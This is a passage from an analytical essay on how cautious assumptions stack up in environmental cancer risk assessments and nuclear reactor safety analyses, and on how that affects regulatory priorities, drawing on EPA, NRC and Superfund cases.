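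The figures only fit if "average" here means the median. On this curve the mean is 6.8 times the median and falls at the 84th percentile. Someone at the 95th percentile is therefore 25 times as susceptible as the median person but only 3.7 times as susceptible as the mean. To correct for the omission, an assessor who starts from the median needs a factor of 25 to protect an individual in the top 5 percent, but 6.8 to count the cancers in a whole population.

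It also matters which person the animal data describe, and no one knew. Finkel considered three possibilities, and his curve gives these results:

| The estimate is right for someone at the | Estimate compared with the population's mean risk | People whose risk is higher than the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of susceptibility | 3.7 times too high | 5% |
| Median | 6.8 times too low | 50% |
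| 5th percentile of susceptibility | 170 times too low | 95% |

Even in the first case, where rodents are more sensitive than almost everyone, the most susceptible 1 percent of people would face about four times the official risk.

In 1994, the National Research Council told the EPA to adopt a default for susceptibility, in a passage that Finkel (2015) quotes. It pointed out that treating all humans as identical is the same as using a factor of 1. It said the EPA should choose a higher number if the Clean Air Act's phrase "the individual most exposed to emissions" meant someone with both high exposure and above-average susceptibility.

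In 2009 another of the council's committees assumed that a person at the 95th percentile of susceptibility is typically about 25 times as susceptible as the median person. It recommended raising estimates of population risk about sevenfold to convert the median person's risk to the population mean. It also wanted separate, higher estimates for highly susceptible individuals.

The sevenfold figure depends heavily on how much susceptibility varies from person to person. If people at the 95th percentile were 10 times as susceptible as the median person, the correction would be only a factor of 2.7. If they were 50 times as susceptible, the top of the range Finkel later gave, it would be a factor of 17.

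### Average or median?

Bogen (2014), in *Does EPA Underestimate Cancer Risks by Ignoring Susceptibility Differences?*, rejected the sevenfold correction. He argued that the EPA's estimates had always described the average person in each exposed group, so they already included the effect of the most susceptible. Finkel (2014), in *EPA Underestimates, Oversimplifies, Miscommunicates, and Mismanages Cancer Risks by Ignoring Human Susceptibility*, answered in the same journal issue that estimates from both animals and people probably describe the median. In a further reply, Bogen (2014) maintained that the bias does not exist.

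Bogen has a good point about human studies. If 1,000 workers develop 30 extra cancers, their average risk is 3 percent, however unequally the risk is spread among them.

But this works fully only at low doses. Suppose workers are exposed to enough of a carcinogen to give the median worker a 10 percent risk. A worker who is 25 times as susceptible can't have a 250 percent risk, so on Finkel's curve the group's average risk is about 22 percent, rather than 68 percent, which is 6.8 times the median. Extrapolating in a straight line from a study of this group would give a potency more than twice the median person's but only about a third of the true low-dose average. If the median worker's risk were 1 percent, the estimate would be about 70 percent of the true average. The remaining shortfall could therefore range from almost nothing to several-fold, and it is larger for chemicals studied at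 high doses. Finkel had also pointed out that workers tend to be healthier than the public and may vary less.

Animal estimates are harder to place because an inbred rat doesn't correspond to any particular percentile of humans. If the conversion from rats to people is based on comparisons with human studies, such as the one by Allen, Crump and Shipp, it should roughly reproduce what those studies measured, which is a group average with the same shortfall. A correction of less than seven is therefore more likely than the full amount, but the human doses in those comparisons were too rough to be sure.

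Finkel and Bogen agreed more about individual differences in susceptibility. According to Finkel, Bogen supported giving higher risk figures for highly susceptible people, but saw this as a matter of equity that should have little effect on policy. Finkel thought the figures should affect policy and that regulators should make a special effort to reduce these people's risks. Bogen conceded that the EPA had yet to explain how its policies dealt with differences in susceptibility.

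The EPA did not adopt the sevenfold correction in the years after the 2009 report. By Finkel's account, the agency was still treating all adults as identical in cancer estimates in 2014, though it had begun adjusting some estimates for exposure in childhood. UCSF PRHE (2025), a University of California program on reproductive health and the environment, writes that the agency typically applies a tenfold factor instead of quantifying how susceptibility changes the risk to affected groups. The program considers that factor too small. If susceptibility varied as widely as in Finkel's curve, a factor of 10 above the median would cover 88 percent of people.

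### Exposures in combination

Asbestos and smoking are the standard counterexample to adding separately estimated risks. Finkel cites a finding that asbestos workers with a history of smoking had more than three times the cancer rate predicted by adding the two excess risks.

Suppose asbestos alone multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 5 and smoking alone multiplies it by 10. Adding the excesses gives 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 times the ordinary risk. If the effects multiply, the combined risk is 50 times the ordinary risk, or 3.6 times as high as the additive estimate. Removing the asbestos would then cut a smoker's risk from 50 to 10 times the ordinary risk. That reduction of 40 is ten times the reduction of 4 expected when asbestos is assessed separately. Finkel also points out that an agency that ignores such combinations can understate the benefit of controlling one of the hazards.

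The same arithmetic suggests that interactions between most pairs of pollutants matter much less. If two chemicals each raise the ordinary risk by 1 percent, adding them gives 2 percent and multiplying them gives 2.01 percent. For a weak pollutant, the interaction matters only when the other risk factor is strong, and smoking is the obvious example. If a quarter of a population smokes, and a pollutant multiplies everyone's existing risk by the same small factor, it will cause 3.25 times as many lung cancers as it would if nobody smoked. Ignoring smoking understates the risk by that much only when the pollutant's potency was measured in animals or nonsmokers, because a study of ordinary workers would already include smokers and count some of the effect.

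### Missing routes and missing chemicals

Early assessments often considered only direct exposure from breathing contaminated air, drinking contaminated water or touching the substance. Researchers then found that indirect exposure could be larger. Some solvents evaporate from hot water, so a person with contaminated tap water may take in more by breathing during a shower than by drinking. Dioxin settles on vegetables and on the plants that cows eat, and Finkel reported that people may get more of it from vegetables and milk than from breathing dust or swallowing soil.

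An assessment can also miss changes over time. Microbes can turn inorganic mercury into methylmercury, which is far more toxic. A rural waste site may threaten few people now and many more after a town grows around it. Critics had given examples in which emissions were falling, so multiplying today's figure by seventy years was too cautious, but Finkel gives examples in which it is not cautious enough, such as a dump that is still taking waste.

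Assessors later fixed some of these omissions. Smith's 1994 simulation of a Superfund site included exposure from showering as a matter of course, so Finkel's 1989 list is a poor guide to what later assessments left out.

The complaint continued in comments on two draft evaluations, for the solvent 1,4-dioxane and the flame retardant HBCD, in which UCSF PRHE (2019) argued that the EPA had excluded known sources of exposure and so significantly underestimated the risks. Denison made a similar charge for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, in *Trump EPA grossly understates workers' risks to 1,4-dioxane*, and accused the agency of ignoring the risks to the general public altogether. These are arguments from parties to a dispute and don't measure the size of the missing exposures.

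When a chemical has neither adequate human studies nor adequate animal tests, the EPA usually calculates no cancer risk for it, so its risk counts as zero in comparisons with other chemicals.

### How far the errors offset each other

The next table takes an example like Nichols and Zeckhauser's, in which each step is set at twice its expected value, and adds one step that is too low. Each figure is the ratio of the estimated risk to the expected risk.

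| Number of doubled steps | No step too low | One step 10 times too low | One step 25 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102 | 41 |

A single large underestimate can therefore cancel three or four modest overestimates. An underestimate by a factor of 25 nearly cancels five doublings, but with the ten doublings in OMB's example, the risk would still be overstated about 40-fold.

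The factor of 25 for susceptibility applies to a person near the top of the range, so defenders can't use it to estimate how many cancers to expect. The right factor for that is at most about 7, and five doublings would still leave the estimate nearly five times too high.

Real assessments seem closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. New Jersey's risk estimate for chloroform in soil was 8.3 in a million, almost nine times the 95th percentile of 0.95 in a million that Burmaster and Harris simulated with a fixed potency. If that potency described the median person and needed the full sevenfold correction, the simulated figure would rise to about 6.5 in a million, and most of the excess would disappear. If Bogen is right, all of the excess would remain. The potency may also have been too high for other reasons, which the simulation did not examine.

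A missing route works differently, because it adds a term to the sum. The true dose is

dose from drinking + dose from showering + dose from food + …

and a margin on drinking covers only the first term. In the groundwater example from Oak Ridge, the default intake was five times the average. If showering delivers as much of the chemical as drinking does, the estimate is still 2.5 times the average total. If showering delivers ten times as much, the estimate is less than half of it. Whether the margin is big enough depends on the size of the missing term, and the assessor chose the margin by looking at how much water people drink. Engineers face the same difficulty, since extra strength against earthquakes does not keep out the sea, as operators learned at Fukushima in 2011.

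Finkel nevertheless thought that caution in some steps could make up for steps that assessors left out, and compared it to the margin that engineers add against failures they haven't identified. He later developed the argument in the National Academies appendix, where he wrote that factors science has not yet accounted for seem more likely to raise a risk than to lower it, though surprises could also show people to be more resistant or less exposed. He is clearly right about routes of exposure, because an overlooked route can only add to the dose. The argument is much less clear for biology, where an undiscovered repair mechanism would lower the risk and an undiscovered sensitivity would raise it.

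### Why critics reject a hidden margin

Finkel himself acknowledged the main weakness, that hedging against factors nobody knows exist can justify any amount of caution. The size of the margin also doesn't depend on the size of the omission. For example, an assessor might double the risk estimates for two chemicals five times each, having missed a factor of 25 for one and nothing for the other. The first estimate would be about right and the second would be 32 times too high. A regulator who saw only the final figures couldn't tell which one was too high.

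The margin starts out larger for some chemicals than for others. Crouch and Omenn (2012), in *Ratcheting up cancer potency estimates*, describe taking the highest animal result as "technically similar to an extreme value statistic". The highest of several results tends to rise as the number of tests grows. If the tests are equally good and differ only by chance, a single result will typically be at the median, the highest of four at the 84th percentile, and the highest of ten at the 93rd. This step therefore gives the largest margin to the chemicals that scientists have tested most, where an unpleasant surprise is probably least likely, whereas stacked safety factors give the largest margin to those tested least.

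Critics could also point out that corrections mostly lowered risk estimates. According to *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* in Resources, every re-evaluation proposed up to the late 1980s did so, generally by about a factor of 10. But because of who pays for new studies, as discussed above, this pattern reflects which errors people looked for more than which errors were common.

Finkel answered that removing the caution without repairing the omissions can make an estimate worse. In 1987 the EPA proposed cutting the potency of dioxin, one of the re-evaluated chemicals, by a factor of 17, partly because the new figure was near the middle of the range between a straight-line model and a threshold model. Suppose the old potency was 17 times too high, and an assessor counts only air and soil, which supply a tenth of the dose, and leaves out food. The original risk estimate is then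 1.7 times too high, and correcting only the potency makes it ten times too low.

This is a reason to correct both errors rather than keep them. In 1989 Finkel wanted anyone proposing a refinement to show that it at least did not make the overall estimate less realistic. In 2014 he wrote that even if cancer estimates did contain larger conservative biases, which he disputed, that would not excuse leaving out susceptibility. By the same principle, a critic can say that leaving out susceptibility does not excuse doubling everything else. An assessor can at least roughly estimate exposure from shower vapor and food, as well as differences between people, and openly include each with its own distribution. The only omissions left are those nobody has thought of, and neither side had a way to calculate the right margin for them.

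## Stacked margins in nuclear safety analysis

Nuclear regulators can compare at least some of their stacked estimates with experiments, because engineers can build a small reactor, let its cooling water escape and measure how hot the fuel gets. Nobody can run a similar test of how far a cancer estimate overshoots, because it would mean exposing people to a carcinogen.

### The cooling rules of 1974

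Water cools the fuel in American power reactors. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes and the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Emergency pumps have to refill the reactor before the heat destroys the cladding, the thin metal tube around the uranium pellets.

In January 1974, federal regulators issued two linked rules for this accident. One, known as 10 CFR 50.46, set limits on the result. The calculated temperature of the cladding must not exceed 2,200°F, and no more than 17 percent of its thickness may oxidize. The other, Appendix K, prescribed how to do the calculation, with a pessimistic assumption for each part of the accident. The text in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, includes these:

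- The reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power, unless the owner can justify a lower figure.
- The fuel gives off 20 percent more decay heat than an industry standard of 1971 indicates.
- Steam reacts with the inside of a burst fuel tube for at least 1.5 inches on either side of the break, and never runs short.

Analysts also had to assume that one piece of safety equipment failed. *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance* describes an early attempt by the manufacturer Combustion Engineering to relax some of these assumptions and get a realistic answer. At the time, nobody had measured how conservative the official method was.

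By 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had fourteen years of research to draw on. In large-break tests at LOFT, a small reactor built to study such accidents, cladding temperatures stayed well below the 2,200°F limit. The NRC wrote in the Federal Register (1988) that Appendix K was "highly conservative" and that real temperatures would be "much lower" than calculated ones, though it did not give the difference in degrees. It had compared the approved calculations with results from its own realistic computer codes. This evidence is better than anyone had for a whole cancer risk estimate, but it is indirect because no one has tested a main-pipe break in a full-sized power reactor.

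Stacking affects a temperature differently from a cancer risk, because separate sources of heat roughly add instead of multiplying. Suppose the best estimate for a plant is 1,400°F, and each of five independent uncertainties could add 150 degrees at its 95th percentile. Adding all five gives 2,150°F. If the errors follow bell curves, the true 95th percentile is only 1,400 + 150 × √5, or about 1,735°F. The stacked figure is at the 99.99th percentile, as it would be if five equally uncertain inputs were multiplied, but it is 415 degrees too high instead of hundreds of times too high. That excess can still restrict a plant. Another 60 degrees would put this plant's stacked figure over the 2,200°F limit, although its true 95th percentile is now 465 degrees below that limit.

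### Realistic models with a stated uncertainty

The 1988 amendment kept the limits but let owners show that a plant met them in either of two ways. They could keep using Appendix K, or they could use a realistic model, estimate its uncertainty and show with "a high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. The NRC accepted the 95th percentile as high enough, but conceded that nobody could calculate it with full rigor for such a complicated accident.

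According to the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), a guide to the new option, a model should predict the mean of the experimental data instead of a bound. An analyst who leaves out an effect should normally widen the uncertainty to cover it rather than add a deliberate bias. Analysts also don't have to combine conditions that can't occur together, such as the uneven power of fresh fuel and the decay heat of old fuel.

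A common way to find the 95th percentile is to draw every uncertain input at random, run the computer model, and repeat. Each run has a 95 percent chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all 59 runs fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The highest of 59 results is therefore at or above the true 95th percentile with 95 percent confidence. The analyst doesn't need to assume a lognormal or any other distribution for the results, but does need realistic ranges for the inputs and a model with the right physics.

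One part of the amendment resembles Finkel's argument that caution in some steps can cover errors in others. Research had shown that a formula in Appendix K, the Dougall–Rohsenow correlation, could overstate how quickly heat passes from the fuel to the coolant and so make the calculated temperature too low. The NRC removed it from the list of acceptable formulas but let plants already using it continue, because their calculations were very conservative overall even with the error. A plant loses this permission once changes to its model cut the calculated temperature by 50°F or more.

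Finkel wanted a margin against unidentified errors, whereas the NRC knew which formula was wrong, had compared complete calculations with realistic ones, and set a point at which the allowance would end. The NRC also kept errors from canceling unnoticed by requiring owners to add up the sizes of all errors and changes, regardless of direction. Under this rule, which still appears in the eCFR, a 40-degree increase in temperature and a 30-degree decrease count as 70 degrees. A total above 50 degrees is significant and must be reported within 30 days.

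The old margin was expensive. According to the Federal Register notice, a plant that could raise its power by 5 percent would save between $18 million and $127 million in replacement energy costs over time. One commenter objected that the NRC was acting only to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that the 1974 margins had been appropriate given how little was known then, but that keeping them would take resources that could improve safety elsewhere. In its guide, the NRC also criticized the effort spent on "assumptions known to be nonphysical".

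The amendment could make a plant safer or less safe. Owners gained more freedom to arrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons struck and weakened the reactor vessel, but they might also install less cooling equipment. The NRC thought the net effect would vary by plant. It also thought large pipe breaks were so unlikely that the choice of method would make little difference to public risk, which would mean that the extra margin had added little safety.

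A later NRC paper reports that most cooling evaluations still followed the old method, Appendix K. It also reports that in September 1999 the agency let Comanche Peak Unit 2, in Texas, raise its power by 1 percent. The increase came from reducing one assumption, the allowance for error in measuring the reactor's power, which better instruments had made partly unnecessary.

### Two estimates of a disaster

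A second comparison covers what happens outside the plant after the fuel melts. In 1982, Sandia National Laboratories published a study to help the NRC decide where reactors could be built. For its most severe release, the study assumed that every safety system failed and that the containment, the strong building around the reactor, gave way after an hour and a half. The NRC's 2012 *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* modeled selected accidents in detail at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and the Surry plant in Virginia. The table shows the SOARCA results for accidents in which operators fail to use the emergency equipment that the NRC required after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

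| | 1982 worst release | SOARCA accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Start of release | 1.5 hours | 3.5 to 45 hours |
| Share of the reactor's iodine released | 45% | mostly 0.5–2%, at most 16% |
| Share of its cesium released | 67% | about 2% or less |
| Early deaths, Peach Bottom | 92 | essentially none |
| Early deaths, Surry | 45 | essentially none |

The NRC gives three reasons for the gap. Research had shown that a reactor core melts more slowly than the older models assumed. The new study also left out some less likely accidents. Finally, the older method chose severe conditions for each part of an accident separately, while the new one followed a single accident from start to finish. This showed that conditions that make one part worse can make another milder.

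At Surry, for example, analysts used to expect a large early release if a steam generator tube burst during an accident, because radioactive material could bypass the containment. In the new calculation, the heat that bursts the tube soon breaks another pipe inside the containment, and the containment then traps most of the material. Assuming the burst tube but ignoring the second break combines conditions that do not occur together. Multiplying bounds as if the inputs were independent would also miss the link between the two breaks.

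The gap in later cancer deaths is smaller. The NRC could not recover the exact basis of the 1982 cancer estimates, so it put the 1982 release into its new model and changed nothing else. The table shows how many times higher the average person's risk of fatal cancer is with the 1982 release.

| Distance from the plant | Peach Bottom, loss of all power | Surry, pipe break outside containment | Surry, burst steam generator tube |
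|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 miles | 16 | 33 | 31 |
| Within 20 miles | 3 | 15 | 27 |
| Within 50 miles | 2.4 | 9 | 23 |

The NRC summarized this as a gap that shrinks from 33-fold to 2.4-fold with distance. But the first number is for Surry and the second is for Peach Bottom, and the gap shrinks less than that at each plant.

The gap probably narrows because a large release makes land uninhabitable, and people who never return receive no further dose there. After a small release, people go home and receive small doses for years, which add up to many cancers under the straight-line model of radiation risk. Both runs used the same estimate of cancer risk per unit of dose, so scientists' upward revision of that estimate, which the NRC also mentions, can't explain the narrowing.

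The annual risk from an accident also depends on how often it is expected to happen. The 1982 study's worst release had a representative frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and SOARCA put the Peach Bottom accident in the table at 3 in 10 million, about 33 times lower. SOARCA's estimate of the cancer risk within ten miles if the accident happens is also 16 times lower, so its annual risk is more than 500 times lower. However, the two estimates describe different accidents, and both annual risks are below 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, the level below which the NRC advised caution about any estimated risk. Even the 1982 release, at its assigned frequency, gives an annual risk about 60 times below the NRC's safety goal of 2 in a million, although that goal is meant to cover all accidents together.

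### What the newer study left out

The main critic was Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that obtained a draft covering Peach Bottom. Lyman (2011), in *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident*, pointed out that within 50 miles the draft's worst accident was still about a third as deadly as the 1982 worst case. He considered that difference meaningless given the uncertainties, and concluded that the NRC had essentially confirmed the old results. The draft's average risk of 160 cancer deaths per million people meant 880 deaths in a population of 5.5 million.

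Lyman's conclusion holds for Peach Bottom at 50 miles, but not for people living close to either plant, and the final report's figures for Surry don't support it at any distance. His criticism of the choice of accidents was stronger. SOARCA generally excluded accidents with a frequency below 1 in a million per reactor-year, or below 1 in 10 million if the containment would fail early or be bypassed. The NRC did not model the 1982 worst case again, which was a large pipe break with early containment failure. It answered that research had shown the causes of such a release to be extremely improbable or physically impossible. The large gap in early deaths therefore depends partly on that judgment, which a realistic model of the remaining accidents cannot test.

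Lyman also objected that averaging over the weather obscures the worst outcomes. In the 1982 estimates for Peach Bottom, the average number of cancer deaths within 500 miles was 2,800, but the peak was 37,000, thirteen times higher. The mean is the right measure of expected harm, as Nichols and Zeckhauser argued, but people planning an evacuation may also want to know the peak. The draft's evacuation assumption was also far from a worst case, with 99.5 percent of people within ten miles gone five and a quarter hours after the warning.

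### British advice on absurd doses

In Britain, nuclear site operators must write a safety case, a documented argument that a facility is safe. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), which the operators wrote for their own analysts, warns that multiplying cautious inputs "can easily lead to a ridiculously unrealistic output value" without the analyst noticing. If an analyst assumes that the amount of radioactive material, the fraction that escapes and the performance of the filters are each ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate.

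One operator routinely calculated both a worst-case and a best-estimate dose. For radioactive material taken into the body, the worst case was about 200 times the best estimate. Analysts who reviewed the best estimate found that it already contained many cautious assumptions and was conservative enough for a safety case, so the worst case was more than 200 times a true best estimate.

The Forum recommends setting typically two inputs at about the 95th percentile and the rest at their means. It adapted this from a 2014 American bulletin that suggested one or two. Suppose the dose is the product of five independent lognormal inputs, each with a 95th percentile ten times its median. If the product of the medians is 1, the true 95th percentile of the dose is 172.

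| Inputs at the 95th percentile | Calculated dose | Percentile | Dose ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100,000 | 99.99 | 745 |
| Two, the rest at their means | 1,900 | 99.2 | 14 |
| One, the rest at their means | 500 | 97.7 | 3.8 |
| None, all at their means | 134 | 94 | 1 |

Setting two inputs high still gives a result 11 times the true 95th percentile here, but the rule stops the overestimate from growing with the number of inputs. With lognormal inputs, each high value is at most 3.87 times that input's mean, so the result can't exceed 15 times the expected dose, however many inputs the calculation has.

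The Forum also gives examples of caution that did harm or wasted effort. Designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, which made it too cold. Operators shut down two, and a later review found that a disused coil could leak, fill with radioactive liquid and expose workers when someone brought it back into service. At another site, an overestimate of the radiation from spent fuel led the operator to install a lock to keep a door shut while fuel was nearby. When workers tested it with real fuel, the door opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the lock.

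Errors on the unsafe side were rarer, according to the Forum, but one of its examples involves a large one. An analyst learned that a building had caught fire twice in ten years, argued that new precautions would prevent any more fires, and assumed a fire frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, which is 2,000 times lower than the building's record. Even if the precautions had prevented nine fires out of ten, the figure would still have been 200 times too low, enough to cancel two tenfold margins elsewhere in the calculation.

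### Fukushima

The Forum warns of "cliff-edge" effects, where conditions slightly beyond the design cause sudden disaster. A building hit by a somewhat stronger earthquake than planned for will probably crack before it collapses, but a tsunami only a little higher than the sea wall can be catastrophic.

The tsunami that hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 was higher than the plant's designers had assumed. An earthquake had already cut off outside power, and the water disabled the backup supplies. Without power to run the cooling systems, three reactors melted down. Margins on the strength of pipes, pumps and buildings did not protect the equipment from flooding.

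Cautious numbers for each component would not have revealed the danger, as a hypothetical plant shows. Suppose outside power fails once in ten years and each of three backups fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 10 million years. A cautious analyst might assume that each backup fails one time in twenty. Those three fivefold margins multiply to 125, and the estimate becomes once in 80,000 years. But if a flood that cuts off outside power and disables all three backups comes once in 1,000 years, the estimated frequency is still 80 times too low. Building a higher wall or moving one backup uphill would reduce the risk, but making the backups more reliable would barely change it.

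The NRC had been studying nearly the same accident. SOARCA's main scenario at Peach Bottom, whose reactors resemble several of those at Fukushima, was an earthquake that cuts off all alternating current. Because SOARCA starts by assuming the power is gone, a mistake about what could cut it off would not affect its estimates of the melting and the release, but would undermine its estimate of how often such an accident happens, which was 3 in a million per reactor-year for the slower version. A per-reactor figure also obscures the possibility that one wave could disable several reactors at once.

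The portable pumps and generators that American plants acquired after 2001 protect plants differently from a margin because they can work regardless of what cut off the power. When SOARCA assumed that operators used them successfully, the core at Peach Bottom stayed undamaged. Lyman doubted that the equipment was reliable, and the NRC did not estimate how likely it was to work.

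## Effects on regulatory priorities and decisions

Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that compounding exaggerates the risks of some substances more than others, which distorts comparisons between them. They agreed that uniform exaggeration would leave comparisons intact. A regulator who knew that every risk figure was 30 times too high could divide each one by 30, or compare the figures with one another, and decide as well as with accurate ones. When the exaggeration varies, officials who learn that assessors always exaggerate will start to discount the numbers, but inconsistently, because they don't know how much to take off each one.

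### Uneven exaggeration

In their example, substance A is really twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk 2-fold and B's 10-fold. If A causes 20 cancers a year and B causes 10, the official estimates are 40 and 100. An agency that can afford to control only one will choose B and prevent 10 cancers when it could have prevented 20. If the two are competing pesticides, banning B could be worse than doing nothing, because farmers would switch to A. If they used it in the same way, the total would rise from 30 cancers a year to 40.

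With ordinary inputs, assessors who follow the same rules can exaggerate one chemical's risk almost four times as much as another's. Multiplying three inputs, each set at its 95th percentile, can give 14 times the mean for one chemical and 53 times for another whose inputs are more uncertain. Nichols and Zeckhauser also expected more exaggeration for new products, because nobody yet knows how much of them people will use. The older product that a new one would replace often has no risk estimate.

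Assessors inflate B's figure five times as much as A's, so B can wrongly rank above A only if A is less than five times as dangerous as B. Carcinogens differ in potency by a factor of nearly 10 million, so a fivefold distortion would seldom reverse the order of two chemicals picked at random. The distortion could be much larger if one estimate multiplies five very uncertain inputs and another uses only one. It would be about 200-fold if each input's 95th percentile were ten times its median.

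Finkel accepted this criticism and called it one of two "very potent arguments" that the critics he was answering had missed. His example is the assumption that someone lives at the boundary of a waste site, in the path of the pollution. This is far too cautious where the nearest house is hundreds of yards away. A regulator might then unknowingly compare an estimate that has a 1 in 10 chance of being too low with one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

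The EPA set at least one priority using an inflated figure. In the late 1970s, it gave high priority to benzene from maleic anhydride plants, based on emission estimates about five times higher than its final ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser don't identify a more serious hazard whose regulation was delayed as a result, so it is unclear whether the inflated figure did any harm.

### A known risk and a doubtful one

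Nichols and Zeckhauser also imagined a person choosing between two chemicals. One certainly carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer for each year of exposure. The other is probably harmless, but has a 5 percent chance of carrying an annual risk of 1 in 1,000. An agency that goes by the highest plausible figure will avoid the second chemical. But the second chemical's expected annual risk is 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000, so choosing the first doubles the person's chance of getting cancer.

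The example is an argument against adopting the worst plausible theory, but not against using a strict 95th percentile. The doubtful chemical has a 95 percent chance of posing no risk, so its 95th percentile is zero, while its 96th is 1 in 1,000. When it is uncertain which of two theories is right, a small change in the odds can move a given percentile from zero to the worst-case risk.

Finkel objected to averaging across theories in this way, because a 50% chance of winning a loaf of bread is not the same as having half a loaf. The analogy fails for one person's cancer risk, since a person either gets cancer or does not, and so only the overall probability of getting it matters.

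The argument has more force for a whole population. If a million people are exposed, the first chemical causes about 100 cancers a year, while the second has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 and otherwise causes none. (Nichols and Zeckhauser give figures one-tenth as large, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The second still has the lower expected number of cancers, 50. But some writers had proposed that the harm from a disaster grows with the square of the number of deaths. By that rule the first chemical scores 100², or 10,000, and the second 0.05 × 1,000², or 50,000, so society should prefer the first.

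Nichols and Zeckhauser were skeptical of this rule even for nuclear accidents, and thought it largely irrelevant to pollutants whose victims are few and scattered. An EPA study that used all the standard cautious assumptions had attributed fewer than 2,000 of the country's 850,000 annual cancers to several dozen airborne substances.

The doubtful chemical looks even better if someone can test it. A regulator could allow it, test it, and switch to the other chemical only if it proved dangerous. After testing, the expected annual risk would be 0.05 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 200,000.

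### Lead and benzene

In 1985 the EPA decided to cut the lead allowed in gasoline. It estimated that the cut would reduce the number of children with potentially hazardous lead levels by 150,000 and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease among middle-aged men. Critics warned that gasoline with less lead was likely to contain more benzene. Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that the agency had estimated the two risks very differently.

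| | Benzene | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure in the studies | several hundred parts per million, at work | at or near the levels people already had |
| Extrapolation | straight line down to several parts per billion | for children, none below the official danger level |
| Adults in the studies | working-age men | mainly white men aged 40 to 59 |
| Adults in the estimate | everyone in the country | white men aged 40 to 59 |

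The benzene estimate extrapolates across a roughly 100,000-fold difference in exposure. For lead, the disputed levels were about half those at which scientists agreed that serious effects occur. If the EPA had treated lead as it treated benzene, it would have extended the result for middle-aged white men to women, other races and other ages, and its estimate would have been many times higher.

The difference in method didn't matter. Even the cautious estimate for benzene from service stations was fewer than four cancers a year, so deaths from lead would still have outnumbered them if the estimate for lead was 1,000 times too high. Further analysis suggested that cutting lead would reduce benzene overall, because some drivers were ruining their catalytic converters by putting leaded gasoline into cars designed for unleaded.

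So the case shows how uneven caution could be within one agency, but it doesn't show that this led to a bad decision. Part of the gap came from effects that the EPA left out of the lead estimate, so using expected values for both risks would have meant raising the lead figure as well as lowering the benzene figure.

Nichols and Zeckhauser believed that the government spent too much on cancer compared with other hazards. They cited a review by John Morrall in which cancer rules tended to cost much more per life saved than safety rules. Some people defend the extra spending by arguing that cancer is a worse way to die. Nichols and Zeckhauser answered that regulators should then give each cancer death more weight rather than exaggerate the risk of cancer.

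### Superfund with average inputs

The Superfund simulations compared risk estimates but mostly left open whether different estimates would lead to different decisions. In *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997) examined this question for 141 sites by replacing the EPA's conservative values for contaminant concentrations, length of exposure and ingestion rates with means. The EPA's estimates were 27 times higher than estimates based on means. Using means would have moved more than 40 percent of the sites that required clean-up into the range where clean-up was discretionary.

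If three inputs are each set at three times their mean, their product is 27 times the product of the means, so the overestimate can be large even if no single default is absurd. The simulations found smaller excesses, usually below tenfold, but they compared the official figure with the 95th percentile of risk instead of the mean.

The study also partly supports the EPA. Clean-up is generally required above a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, and nearly 60 percent of the sites stayed above that level with average inputs. Using the mean length of exposure also has the same drawback as Belzer's drinking-water example, because it leaves out the next family to move in.

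Some of the conservatism at Superfund sites came from assumptions about land use rather than from the choice of percentiles. Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, point out that the EPA assumed people would build homes wherever this was feasible, without considering how likely it was. They quote Stephen Breyer's account of a New Hampshire dump in a swamp where no children played. The soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts on 70 days a year, and the last party in the case was disputing another $9.3 million to burn it, which would have made it safe to eat on 245 days. An expected-value estimate would have multiplied the risk by the small chance that children would ever eat dirt there.

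The two researchers also criticize the EPA for ignoring how many people were exposed. *The Superfund Debate*, a review of their book in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that counting people gives little value to threats that only a few neighbors face. Suppose that five people each face a risk of 1 in 100, while 100,000 others each face 1 in 100,000. The expected number of cancers is one in the second group and only 0.05 in the first, although each person in the first group faces 1,000 times the risk. An official has to decide whether total cancers or individual risk matters more, and neither a mean nor an upper-bound risk estimate can settle that question.

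Better estimates might not have changed many decisions. Viscusi and Hamilton, in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied 130 sites and found that regulators' target risk levels depended largely on politics and on biases in how people perceive risk. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund* is more favorable, finding that the EPA balanced benefits and costs at 110 sites as far as the law allowed. Both studies examined past decisions. The 40 percent figure therefore describes how sites would be reclassified, and even with the new estimates, officials might still have cleaned up many of them.

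### The price of each kind of error

Finkel's main reply was that no summary figure is neutral, because each implies a view about which errors are worse. His 19-to-1 reading of the 95th percentile is exactly right if the cost of an error is proportional to its size. Suppose each unit of underestimation costs society 19 times as much as each unit of overestimation. Raising the estimate slightly helps if the true risk is higher and hurts if it is lower, and the two effects balance when

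19 × chance that the true risk is higher = chance that it is lower

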